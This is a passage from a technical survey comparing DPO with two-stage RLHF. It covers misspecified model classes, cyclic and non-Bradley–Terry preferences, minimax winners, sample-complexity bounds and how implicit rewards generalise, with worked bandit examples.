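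AuxDPO does not solve this problem. By symmetry, the gradient of the average reward is zero at the reference policy, so the natural gradient step is zero and AuxDPO returns θ = 0. RLHF finds an improvement that is too far from the reference policy for a local approximation to capture.

DPO beats RLHF when the policy class is unrestricted but the reward model must score response 3 as the average of responses 1 and 2. By the same symmetry, the fitted reward is equal for all three responses, so reinforcement learning stays at the uniform policy. DPO needs no separate reward model and recovers π*, which has a J of 0.96 at β = 0.1.

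The table gives the general result for each combination, along with the values of J in this bandit problem at β = 0.1.

| Class that is too weak | General result | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both methods reach π* | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy class only | RLHF reaches the best policy in the class, and DPO may not | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Reward class only | DPO reaches π*, and RLHF may not | 0.67 | 0.96 |
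| Both, with identical limits | Both methods reach the same policy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both, with different limits | Either method can do better | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Some of the constructions behind the last row are contrived. In the one shown, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly scores response 1 above response 2. RLHF learns nothing from the data, but its policy still improves because any move away from θ = 0 makes response 3 rarer. In another construction, a more flexible reward model leads RLHF to a worse policy than DPO's, but the two values of J are 0.890139 and 0.890143. These examples prove that no general ranking exists when both classes are too weak, but they give little indication of how large the differences are in practice.

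The case with only a weak reward class can arise in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system that used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. They also tested the combinations on GPT-2 models. They show that collecting new comparisons during training does not necessarily correct DPO's failure when only the policy class is too weak.

An earlier comparison was more favourable to DPO. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are linear in a set of features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features, up to normalisation. When the true reward is not linear in the features, their bound for RLHF contains a constant error that more data cannot remove. Their bound for DPO contains β times a KL divergence between the restricted optimum and π*, and they conclude that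 a suitable β controls this error.

A smaller β reduces such a term unless the divergence grows enough to offset it. In Shi and colleagues' bandit problem, DPO's policy is uniform at every β, while π* becomes more concentrated as β falls. The product of β and the divergence of DPO's policy from π* is 0.29 at β = 0.1 and rises towards 1/3 as β approaches zero, so lowering β doesn't correct the error caused by the policy class.

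### Whether large models are nearly unrestricted

These policy classes are all tiny, but Gopalan argues in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that the problem also applies to networks with billions of parameters. As mentioned at the start, such a model still has far too few weights to adjust every response's probability independently.

Counting parameters correctly shows that the class cannot represent the optimal policy for most reward functions, but almost all of those functions assign scores with no pattern, and nobody wants to train a model on them. The count doesn't show whether the class contains a policy close to π* for the reward that people actually have, which is what matters.

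Large models also differ from the one-parameter example in how many pairs they can fit. In that example, DPO goes wrong because it can't fit all the pairs at once and fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. A network with more parameters than the dataset has comparisons can often fit every pair. Errors would then appear on responses outside the dataset, where they are hard to distinguish from the coverage problems described earlier. Conflicts between pairs are more likely when developers freeze most of the network or train only a small add-on to it.

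A stronger argument for taking the restriction seriously comes from the way language models generate text. The reward applies to a finished response, but the policy has to choose one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what this requires. Call the prompt and the tokens so far the state s, and let V(s) be the best penalised reward obtainable from that state onwards. If token a leads to the state s′, the optimal policy satisfies

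β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

A token gains probability if it brings an immediate reward or leads to a state with a higher value V. When this equation is summed over a whole response, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving the total reward minus V at the prompt, where V equals β log Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that token-by-token DPO can represent every class of equivalent reward functions, and therefore learn the optimal policy for any reward given to individual tokens. The theorem assumes that the policy can take any value at every token, so it does not answer the objection about restricted policy classes. It shows that generating text in steps loses nothing in principle, but not that a particular network can represent the optimal policy.

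Shi and colleagues use the same equations to argue that the policy has the harder job. If only finished responses receive a reward, the value of a partial response is

V(s) = β log E[ exp(r/β) ],

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference policy might complete it. The reward model has to judge only the text in front of it. The policy has to encode, at every token, a summary of all possible continuations, and this summary depends on the reward, the reference policy and β.

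Suppose a response begins with token a or token b, each with a reference probability of 0.5. After b, the reward is always 1. After a, the reference policy produces a response with reward 2 in 10% of cases and reward 0 otherwise. At β = 1, the value after a is log(0.1e² + 0.9) = 0.49, less than the value of 1 after b, so π* begins with a only 38% of the time. At β = 0.1, the value after a is 1.77, and π* begins with a more than 99.9% of the time. The better first token changes from b to a, even though the reward function is the same, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move almost all its later probability to the good continuation.

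DPO does seem to learn something about individual tokens. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored two summaries of a post about a job offer. One contained a false salary and a false job title, and these errors stood out in the implicit rewards of individual tokens. The researchers also had the model keep several partial responses as it searched for the most probable complete response. Keeping five raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points, but keeping more lowered the win rate and made the summaries much longer. The token-level values were evidently useful, but not accurate enough for a wider search.

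Shi and colleagues' claim that the policy always faces a more complex target than the reward model is too strong. Suppose all responses have the same length, the reference policy draws each token independently of the earlier ones, and the reward is a sum of fixed scores for individual tokens. The value of a partial response then depends only on the rewards already earned and the number of tokens left. The optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the token, not its position, which is no harder to represent than the reward. But the rewards that developers care about usually depend on the whole response, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs, and for those the argument is convincing.

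Swamy and colleagues point out that the reward model is usually at least as large as the policy and often starts from the same checkpoint, so a difference in the size of the two model classes can't explain much. They suggest that for many tasks checking an answer is easier than producing one, and that a simple reward is then easier to learn from limited data than the policy it implies, even with the same architecture. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. If this is right, RLHF can outperform DPO even when both networks are large enough to represent their targets, and making the policy larger would not by itself remove that advantage.

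## When no single reward explains the preferences

A larger network can fix the errors in the previous section, which come from a policy class too small for the reward, but not the errors in this section. These arise when the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model for any reward, even if the policy can be any distribution and the data are unlimited. There is then no reward to put into the formula for π*, so "recovering the optimal policy" needs a new definition.

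### The condition on every three responses

Bradley–Terry log-odds are reward differences, and around any three responses the rewards cancel:

( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) + ( r(y₂) − r(y₃) ) + ( r(y₃) − r(y₁) ) = 0.

So the true log-odds, written f*(y,y′), must also sum to zero around every triple. Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl and prove the converse, that a Bradley–Terry reward exists if the curl is zero for every triple. For any fixed response y₀, one such reward r(y) is the log-odds that y beats y₀, because the zero sum for y, y′ and y₀ gives f*(y,y′) = r(y) − r(y′).

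Preferences can fail this test even when they give a consistent ranking. Suppose that in the running example labellers prefer B to A, C to B and C to A, each 73% of the time. This ranks C first, B second and A third, but the Bradley–Terry model requires 88% for the last pair, and the log-odds around the cycle sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward can rank the responses correctly exactly when the preferences are transitive. DPO needs more than a correct ranking, because it also has to match how strongly labellers prefer one response to another.

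### What a cycle costs

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.731. The log-odds sum to 3, and no reward can match these probabilities or even score the winner above the loser in all three pairs.

If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the implicit rewards that minimise the loss are equal for all three responses. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the preferences unchanged, so if the rewards (a, b, c) minimise the loss, (c, a, b) and (b, c, a) do too. The loss is convex in the rewards, so the average of these three minimisers, which gives every response the same reward, is also a minimiser. It is the only one, up to an added constant, because the loss is strictly convex in the reward differences.

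With equal implicit rewards, no response gains or loses probability, so DPO returns the reference policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), at every β. The loss is 0.693, as it was before training. A predictor that could choose a separate probability for each pair would reach 0.582. (Minimising the loss no longer maximises contextual preference accuracy either: equal rewards score 50%, while any policy with implicit rewards in the order A, B, C scores 58%.)

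Two-stage RLHF does no better, because its reward model also scores the responses equally, so moving the policy away from π_ref cannot increase the reward. The earlier result that unrestricted RLHF and DPO have the same solutions when π_ref is positive everywhere holds without the Bradley–Terry assumption, so a failure of that assumption is not in itself a reason to prefer RLHF to DPO.

Wills and colleagues measure the size of the problem by the triangle-curl, I(f*), which is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the compared responses. Their bounds on the lowest excess loss that a class of reward functions can reach are

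(δ²/6) · I(f*) ≤ lowest excess loss ≤ (approximation error) + I(f*)/24.

The upper bound comes from replacing f* with the closest set of reward differences, in which each response's reward is its average log-odds against a random opponent. This leaves a mean squared error of I(f*)/3. The curvature of the logistic loss is small enough that a squared error in the log-odds increases the loss by at most an eighth of that squared error, and the factors of 3 and 8 together give the 24 in the bound. The approximation error measures how closely the class can match those rewards. The lower bound holds only if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ.

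In the cycle, three independent draws include all three responses with probability 2/9. The curl is then 3 or −3, and otherwise zero, so the mean squared curl is I(f*) = 9 × 2/9 = 2. The excess loss is 0.074, which lies between the lower bound of 0.024 (with δ close to 0.269) and the upper bound of 0.083. It is two thirds of the gap between 0.693 and 0.582, because a third of independently drawn pairs compare a response with itself and add no excess loss.

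Wills and colleagues show that, for networks with ReLU activations, the approximation error goes to zero as depth and width grow. The triangle-curl doesn't change as the network grows, because it depends only on the preferences and on which responses people compare. However many parameters a policy has, it assigns one implicit reward to each response, so the reward differences around any three responses always sum to zero.

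More data does not solve the problem either. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* tests this with small networks and 16 items, using preferences altered to break Bradley–Terry form while keeping the same best-fitting reward. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in estimating that reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 when the preferences did have Bradley–Terry form.

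It is hard to say whether real preference datasets have a large triangle-curl. Wills and colleagues leave estimating it to future work, and a dataset with one verdict per pair contains very little information about the log-odds.

### The choice of pairs changes the answer

When no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences, the minimiser depends on how often each pair is compared, even if the policy is unrestricted. In the cycle, π_ref gives every response the same implicit reward and so predicts 50% for every pair. This underestimates A's win rate over B and C's win rate over A by 0.231 each. Comparisons of A and B therefore raise A's reward, and comparisons of C and A lower it. These effects cancel only if the two pairs are equally common. The same is true of B's and C's rewards, so any unequal counts move the policy away from π_ref.

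The table shows the result at β = 1. The preferences are the same in every row.

| Comparisons in the data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A–B twice as often as each other pair | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| No C–A comparisons | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| No A–B comparisons | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| No B–C comparisons | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

With one pair missing, DPO fits the other two perfectly and predicts the wrong winner for the third pair. A developer could give any of the three responses the highest implicit reward by choosing which pair to leave out. Small imbalances in how often each pair is compared also matter more at the values of β that developers use. At β = 0.1, comparing A and B twice as often as the other pairs raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.93.

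If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same sampling distribution μ, DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by their average win rate against μ. Where the slope of the population loss is zero, each response's predicted average win rate against μ equals its true one, and a higher implicit reward means a higher predicted win rate. IPO uses the average win rate more directly. Chen and colleagues show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that its policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the average win rate divided by β, then rescales.

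DPO can therefore rank a response that beats every other response below one of them. Suppose that A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. Social choice theorists call A the Condorcet winner. If all three are sampled equally often, B has the higher average win rate because it beats C so often. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO then gives A a probability of about 0.34, B 0.52 and C 0.14. A gets the highest probability only if C makes up less than one ninth of the sampled responses.

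Chen and colleagues prove that under IPO, no single μ ranks the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences, although for any given set some μ does. They also construct transitive preferences for which the best response can rank anywhere except last, depending on μ. IPO and DPO rank responses by the same win rates, so these results also apply to DPO's implicit rewards.

The order of the responses can't be reversed if the preferences satisfy a condition that Chen and colleagues call strong transitivity. This means that if X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, X must beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. A better response then does at least as well against every opponent, so its average win rate can't be lower under any μ. The earlier example with three preferences of 73% is strongly transitive, but its probabilities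 still depend on the data. At β = 1, they are about (0.27, 0.32, 0.42) when each pair is compared equally often and (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) when the comparisons between A and C are left out.

Chen and colleagues also looked for cycles in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For prompts with four responses, they compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality. After filtering, they had 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Labellers don't switch criteria at random, so these proportions are weak evidence of how common cycles are in real comparisons.

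Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, describe the learned policy without mentioning rewards at all. If the winning responses come from a distribution π_w and the losing ones independently from π_l, DPO returns

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β).

They state that this holds even if the Bradley–Terry assumption fails. But *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that independent winners and losers always produce Bradley–Terry preferences, with reward log(π_w/π_l), so the formula does not cover cyclic preferences. It does apply when developers take winners from a strong model and losers from a weak one. The reward in such data measures how much likelier the strong model is than the weak one to write a response, and it exists even if nobody has compared the responses.

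Ordinary labelled pairs usually break the independence assumption. In the running example, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and all pairs are equally common. Putting the observed frequencies of winners and losers into the formula gives (0.10, 0.24, 0.66) at β = 1, while DPO returns (0.18, 0.29, 0.53).

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the winners limits what DPO can achieve. At β = 1, with losers drawn from π_ref, their formula returns exactly π_w, but at smaller β it can give a policy with a higher average reward than the winners. If the winners are A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their average reward is 1.3. At β = 0.1, the formula gives C more than 99.9% of the probability, which raises the average reward to almost 2.

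### Optimality without a reward

One alternative to the highest-reward policy is the minimax winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from social choice theory. It treats preference learning as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred response. A minimax winner always exists, even when the preferences contain cycles.

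In the cycle above, the minimax winner gives each response a probability of one third. The policy DPO produces with equal counts, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), is not a minimax winner, since a policy that always answers C beats it 55% of the time. DPO would produce the minimax winner if the reference policy were uniform, but only by coincidence.

Swamy and colleagues give an example where a uniform reference policy doesn't help. Response a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The only minimax winner is the policy with probabilities 5/12 for a, 5/12 for b and 1/6 for c. Each response wins exactly half the time against it.

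To show that DPO never picks this policy, they compare the policy's DPO loss with that of the uniform reference policy when all pairs are equally common. Both policies give a and b equal probability, so both have a loss of log 2 on that pair. On the other two pairs, the minimax winner's losses are log(1 + (2/5)^β) and log(1 + (5/2)^β). Their sum exceeds the reference policy's total of 2 log 2 for every positive β (at β = 1, it is 1.59 against 1.39). The reference policy therefore always has the lower loss, so the minimax winner can't be the minimiser.

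The best-fitting implicit rewards are about −0.42 for a, 0.42 for b and 0 for c. At β = 1, DPO returns a policy that chooses a, b and c with probabilities 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31. At β = 0.1, the policy chooses b more than 98% of the time, and one that always answers a would beat it in 69% of comparisons.

RLHF also fails to find the minimax winner here. Swamy and colleagues argue this using a simplified reward model that scores b at 1 and the others at 0. The fitted rewards rank c above a, so with a uniform reference policy RLHF gives c more probability than a, while the minimax winner gives c less probability than a.

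They also ran a small experiment with three options and three groups of people. Each group's preferences were transitive, but the combined preferences were cyclic. Their method, which rewards a response for its win rate against the current policy, came very close to the minimax winner across different group sizes. Reinforcement learning with a continually updated reward model typically settled on a single option.

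The minimax winner is not obviously what developers should want. Its definition includes no penalty for moving away from π_ref, so it differs from π* even when a reward exists. For example, with the true rewards 0, 1 and 2, it always answers C. It is a reasonable standard when no reward explains the preferences, but missing it is a different failure from missing the regularised optimum.

### When labellers choose from more than two responses

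When labellers choose from more than two responses, the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of choosing a response proportional to exp(r). It therefore also assumes that the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on what else is on the list, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences over text violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because many responses are near-copies of one another. Suppose that 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another. Labellers choose among two interchangeable answers of the popular kind and one of the other kind. The popular answers get 30% of the choices each, and the minority answer gets 40%. A model that assumes IIA therefore assigns the minority answer the higher reward, by log(4/3) ≈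 0.29. With only one answer of each kind, it would correctly favour the popular one.

Xu and colleagues prove that both DPO and two-stage RLHF fail in this way with lists of three or more responses if the popular kind's support is below a threshold that depends on the list length and the reference policy. For a reference policy that gives the popular kind 80% of the time, the threshold is 60% with three responses and 66% with four. For pairs it is always 50%, so any majority is enough to avoid the failure. In their theorems the popular kind's probability falls to zero because the KL penalty becomes negligible as the dataset grows. At a fixed β the damage is limited but can still be large. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.29 multiplies the odds of the minority answer by about 18.

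Standard DPO uses pairs, but the problem can return if developers build those pairs from choices among listed responses. If each chosen response counts as beating every other response on its list, the minority answer in the example wins 57% of its recorded comparisons with each popular one. These pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so the error would be undetectable from the pairs alone, and DPO would recover the regularised optimum for a reward that most people disagree with.

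Xu and colleagues found the same reversal in a trained reward model. They used one factual question, and GPT-4, standing in for human labellers, chose GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. The reward model matched about 70% of test choices when trained on pairs, but fewer than half when trained on lists of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer. The test was narrow, but the theory predicts this result.

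### Pooling people who disagree

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person is consistent. For example, three equally large groups could each follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The first group ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. In the pooled data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 53% of the time. If the groups were certain of their preferences, the figure would be 67%, so noise in individual judgements weakens the pooled cycle. At 53%, the cycle adds only about 0.0015 to the loss.

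Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how pooling interacts with the features available to a reward model. They split the excess loss exactly into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as identical, and an agreement cost, which comes from fitting a single reward to the preferences that those features still capture. Finer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing cycles in the preferences.

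In their example, each response in a cycle beats the next two thirds of the time. A model given only one of two features must assign two of the responses the same reward. Averaged over these two responses, every preference the feature can capture becomes a tie, so the excess loss of 0.057 per compared pair is all embedding loss. A model given both features has no embedding loss, but its best-fitting rewards are still equal, so the same 0.057 is agreement cost.

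Dong and colleagues report this pattern for RLHF and DPO on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes and sushi. They also find that the total excess loss is often lowest with an intermediate number of features, and conclude that richer representations can hurt. The decomposition alone does not support that conclusion. If the finer features include all the information in the coarser ones, a model with the finer features can use any reward available to the coarser model, so its best possible loss cannot be higher. A rise in the total must have another cause, such as incomplete training or a limit on the rewards.

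Pooling can also lead DPO to favour the response with the lower average reward, even when the pooled data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as they always do with only two responses. Suppose that 70% of people prefer B to A by 1 unit of reward, and the other 30% prefer A to B by 10. B wins 51% of pooled comparisons, so DPO raises its probability relative to π_ref. But the average reward of A is higher by 2.3, because the minority's preference is much stronger. *Distortion of AI Alignment* by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measures how much is lost by combining such people's preferences into a single policy or ranking. DPO does recover the regularised optimum for the reward implied by the pooled comparisons, but that reward isn't the average of people's rewards. An RLHF reward model trained on the same comparisons would have the same problem.

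## How many comparisons DPO needs

The errors described in the previous two sections come from the policy class or the preferences, and more data does not remove them. But if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can represent π*, DPO and two-stage RLHF both reach π* with unlimited data. With finite data, each method only estimates π*, and one may need many more comparisons than the other to get equally close.

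### What a comparison is worth

If labellers judge a single pair n times and the better response wins each comparison with probability p, the estimated reward gap is the log-odds of the observed win rate. Its standard error is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

| True reward gap | Win rate of the better response | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 950 |
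| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

Large gaps take many comparisons to measure because the worse response almost never wins, but errors in measuring them often do little harm to the policy. If π* gives the better response probability q, the average shortfall in J is roughly q(1 − q) / (2βn p(1 − p)). With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, q equals p, so the shortfall is 1/(2n) however large the gap. The shortfall is greater when the reference policy strongly favours the worse response. If the reference policy exactly offsets a gap of 5, so that π* gives each response half the probability, the shortfall is about 19/n.

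General guarantees are much more pessimistic. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, restate one for DPO in which the shortfall is at most of order

√( C R² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where rewards lie between 0 and R, C measures coverage, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the comparisons this bound requires by about 220 million, while the table shows a 30-fold increase for a single pair. The exponential factor gives no reason to prefer RLHF, since bounds for reward learning contain a similar one.

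Viano and colleagues show that accurate ratings of how much better the winner is can remove the exponential factor. One of their methods, ML-RDPO, adds a penalty to the DPO loss for any mismatch between the implicit reward gap and the rated gap. If the ratings are exact, π* minimises both the DPO loss and the penalty. Another, RDPO, adds the ratings to the reward in the RLHF objective, which changes the optimum. In the running example, if the ratings are exact and both of RDPO's penalty weights are 1, its target is the regularised optimum for β = 0.5.

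A textbook result gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons a model with many weights needs. If the model is correct and the number of comparisons n is much larger than its number of free weights d, maximum likelihood has an average excess loss of about d/(2n). The calibration bound given earlier guarantees contextual preference accuracy within one percentage point of the maximum once the excess loss is below 0.00005. A model with 1,000 weights would need about 10 million comparisons to bring its average excess loss down to that level.

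Wills and colleagues prove a bound that also covers neural networks if the implicit rewards are clipped to lie between −B and B. The bound includes errors from network size and from preferences that don't fit a Bradley–Terry reward, plus two sampling terms. One sampling term grows with the network's capacity to fit random labels. The other is 2M√(log(2/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of comparisons, M = log(1 + e^(2B)) and 1 − α is the confidence level. Even at B = 1 and 95% confidence, this term alone stays above 0.00005 until n reaches about 13 billion. They don't specify how large the network should be for a given n, so the theorem doesn't give an overall rate at which the error falls as n grows.

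### When both methods return the same policy

In a linear bandit, the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(y) = βθᵀψ(y), where ψ(y) lists the d features of response y and θ holds their weights. The matching policy class is

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( θᵀψ(y) ).

The implicit rewards of these policies are, up to a constant, exactly the rewards that the reward model can represent. As in the earlier case, where both classes had identical limits, DPO and RLHF therefore return the same policy for any dataset. Shi and colleagues use this case to show that a difference in sample complexity must have another source.

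The running example is a linear bandit with one feature per response. If B beats A in 70 of 100 comparisons and C beats B in 76 of 100, the fitted reward gaps are 0.85 and 1.15 instead of 1 each. At β = 1, both methods return a policy of about (0.19, 0.26, 0.55), whose J is 0.002 below that of π*.

### Bounds that seem to separate them

Nika and colleagues nevertheless derived different rates for the two methods with linear rewards and log-linear policies. Write d_R for the number of reward features and d_P for the number of policy features. Leaving out constants and coverage, the shortfall on J is of order

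√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

With 1,000 features of each kind and β = 0.1, the formulas give 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO at 10,000 comparisons. The two are equal at 100,000, and at a million DPO is better, at 0.01 compared with 0.03 for RLHF. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO seems better when n is much larger than the number of features, and RLHF when n is smaller. However, their DPO theorem holds only for large enough n, so it doesn't establish that RLHF is better when n is smaller.

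If the reward and the policy use the same features, and limits on the size of the weights don't interfere, the two methods return the same policy and so have the same shortfall. DPO's apparent lead then comes from a difference in the proofs. The smaller bound applies to both methods, and at a fixed β that is the one that falls like 1/n. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) cites d/n as the known lower bound for linear rewards with d features when there is no privacy requirement.

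A difference between the number of policy features (d_P) and the number of reward features (d_R) can affect how many comparisons DPO needs, because DPO must estimate a weight for every policy feature, including those irrelevant to the reward. The DPO theorem assumes that the policy features can express every reward in the class, so d_P is normally at least as large as d_R.

Nika and colleagues mainly measure average reward without the KL penalty, and on that measure DPO loses its faster rate. At a fixed β, even π* falls short of the highest possible reward, and more data doesn't reduce that shortfall. A developer who cares only about average reward should therefore lower β as the dataset grows, but this raises DPO's other error term, d_P/(βn). The two errors balance when β is of order √(d_P/n), and their total is then of the same order. This total shrinks with n at the same rate as the RLHF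 bound, so the two bounds differ only in their numbers of features.

Shi and colleagues measure performance by J instead, since both methods were designed to maximise it.

### A simple reward with a complicated policy

Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward model and the policy have equally many weights but the reward model has a simpler target. Each response consists of two tokens, a and b. The first token has d features, ψ(a), and the reward is

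r(a,b) = β ( sᵀψ(a) + uᵀψ(a) + g(b) ).

Only k of the d weights in s are nonzero, while u has many nonzero weights. The reward model receives uᵀψ(a) + g(b) as a feature of the completed response, with the correct weight already set, so it only has to learn s.

The policy receives the same feature when it chooses the second token, but the term uᵀψ(a) has no effect on that choice. It is the same for every second token b, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised to sum to 1. The term is part of the first token's value, in the sense of the token-level value function described earlier, so the first token's weights have to supply it. Their target is therefore s + u. With four features, s = (2, 0, 0, 0) and u = (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, 0.4) give (2.5, −0.3, 0.8, 0.4), which has no zeros to exploit.

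The table gives the order of the mean squared error in reward differences over the pairs in the dataset. The last column uses d = 1,000, k = 10 and 6.9 million comparisons. The formulas omit constants, so the rows can be compared only roughly.

| Method | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with at most k nonzero weights | k log d / n | 0.00001 |
| Reward model with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights | √(k log d / n) | 0.003 |
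| DPO | d / n | 0.00014 |

The rates for the reward model are upper bounds. For DPO, Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d/n. It holds once n is at least of order d² log d, or 6.9 million here. With that many comparisons, the best reward model's error is about 14 times smaller than DPO's.

The separation is real but narrow. Fitting the reward model in the top row requires finding the best 10 of 1,000 features, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them. The method in the middle row is practical to compute, but its bound is larger than the DPO lower bound at every n for which the latter holds. The theorem therefore proves no advantage for the practical method, though that method's bound may be loose.

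The lower bound also treats u as unknown to DPO, although u affects features that both methods receive. A modified DPO could subtract u from the first token's weights and look for a remainder with at most k nonzero entries. It would then solve the same problem as the best reward model, with the same error. The limit therefore comes from how DPO searches, not from the information in the comparisons. Ordinary DPO doesn't subtract u, however, and in a real language model nobody would know what to subtract.

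The gap between RLHF and DPO is weaker when measured by J. RLHF's shortfall is at most of order √(dk log d / n), and DPO's is at least of order d²/n. With the same d and k, these bounds are 0.10 and 0.14 at 6.9 million comparisons. Beyond about 14 million, the lower bound for DPO drops below the upper bound for RLHF, and the theorem no longer shows that RLHF is better. In the proof of the lower bound, the vocabulary and the reference policy also depend on DPO's estimation error, so the proof doesn't describe one fixed task on which DPO always does badly.

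Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimators are tailored to the task and that the theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens. The data are also unusual, since the second token of every response repeats the first. The researchers expect the general effect to occur beyond this setting, because a policy's target always mixes the reward with the reference policy.

How much this matters in practice depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which an effective reward model needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of a pretrained network's features. With 1,000 features, that sparsity would reduce the best reward model's advantage from 14-fold to between two- and three-fold, again ignoring constants.

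### How the implicit reward treats new responses

These rates measure error on the pairs in the dataset. But a language model mostly produces responses outside the dataset, and in DPO the implicit reward of a new response directly determines its probability. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the same networks, and measured how often each gave the preferred response in an unseen pair the higher reward.

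An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. If two responses mean the same thing and have similar representations, training on one also changes the score of the other. DPO's implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so training on one response may not improve the reward of another that says the same thing in different words.

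Razin and colleagues analyse one-token responses and a network whose internal representations stay fixed. Each token then has its own output weights, and a comparison changes only the weights of the two tokens in it. They prove that DPO's implicit reward difference between two tokens that never appear in training stays at zero, so accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%, however many comparisons of other tokens the dataset contains. An ordinary reward model can rank the unseen tokens correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

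On longer responses, implicit rewards can do worse than chance. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer four phrases expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Ordinary reward models and implicit rewards were both 100% accurate on the original phrases. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models stayed at 100%, but the implicit rewards fell to about 2%, because raising the probability of one wording had lowered that of others with the same meaning.

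The differences were smaller on a general chat dataset, and in one case the order reversed. The table gives averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75% | 65% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |

Shi and colleagues cite these results as support for their theory, but the results support it only partly. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to reliance on particular tokens, not to a loss of sparsity, and object that Shi and colleagues' construction requires non-standard reward models. Neither account explains why the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code. The section "Controlled tests with language models" covers Shi and colleagues' own test of sample size, which uses GPT-2.

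Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because a policy must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, yet the policy itself produced no valid routes.

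DPO could fail this way even if it had recovered π*. If the reward for valid routes is 1 higher than for invalid ones, π* can raise their total probability to at most e^(1/β) times the reference policy's, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. If the reference policy finds a valid route once in a trillion attempts, π* would then find one about once in 45 million.

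## Collecting new comparisons during training

So far the dataset has stayed fixed while the policy changed. Online DPO keeps collecting comparisons during training, usually between responses from the current policy. This directly addresses the coverage problem. It can also produce a better policy when the policy class is too small, though not always.

### How a round works

Online DPO repeats four steps:

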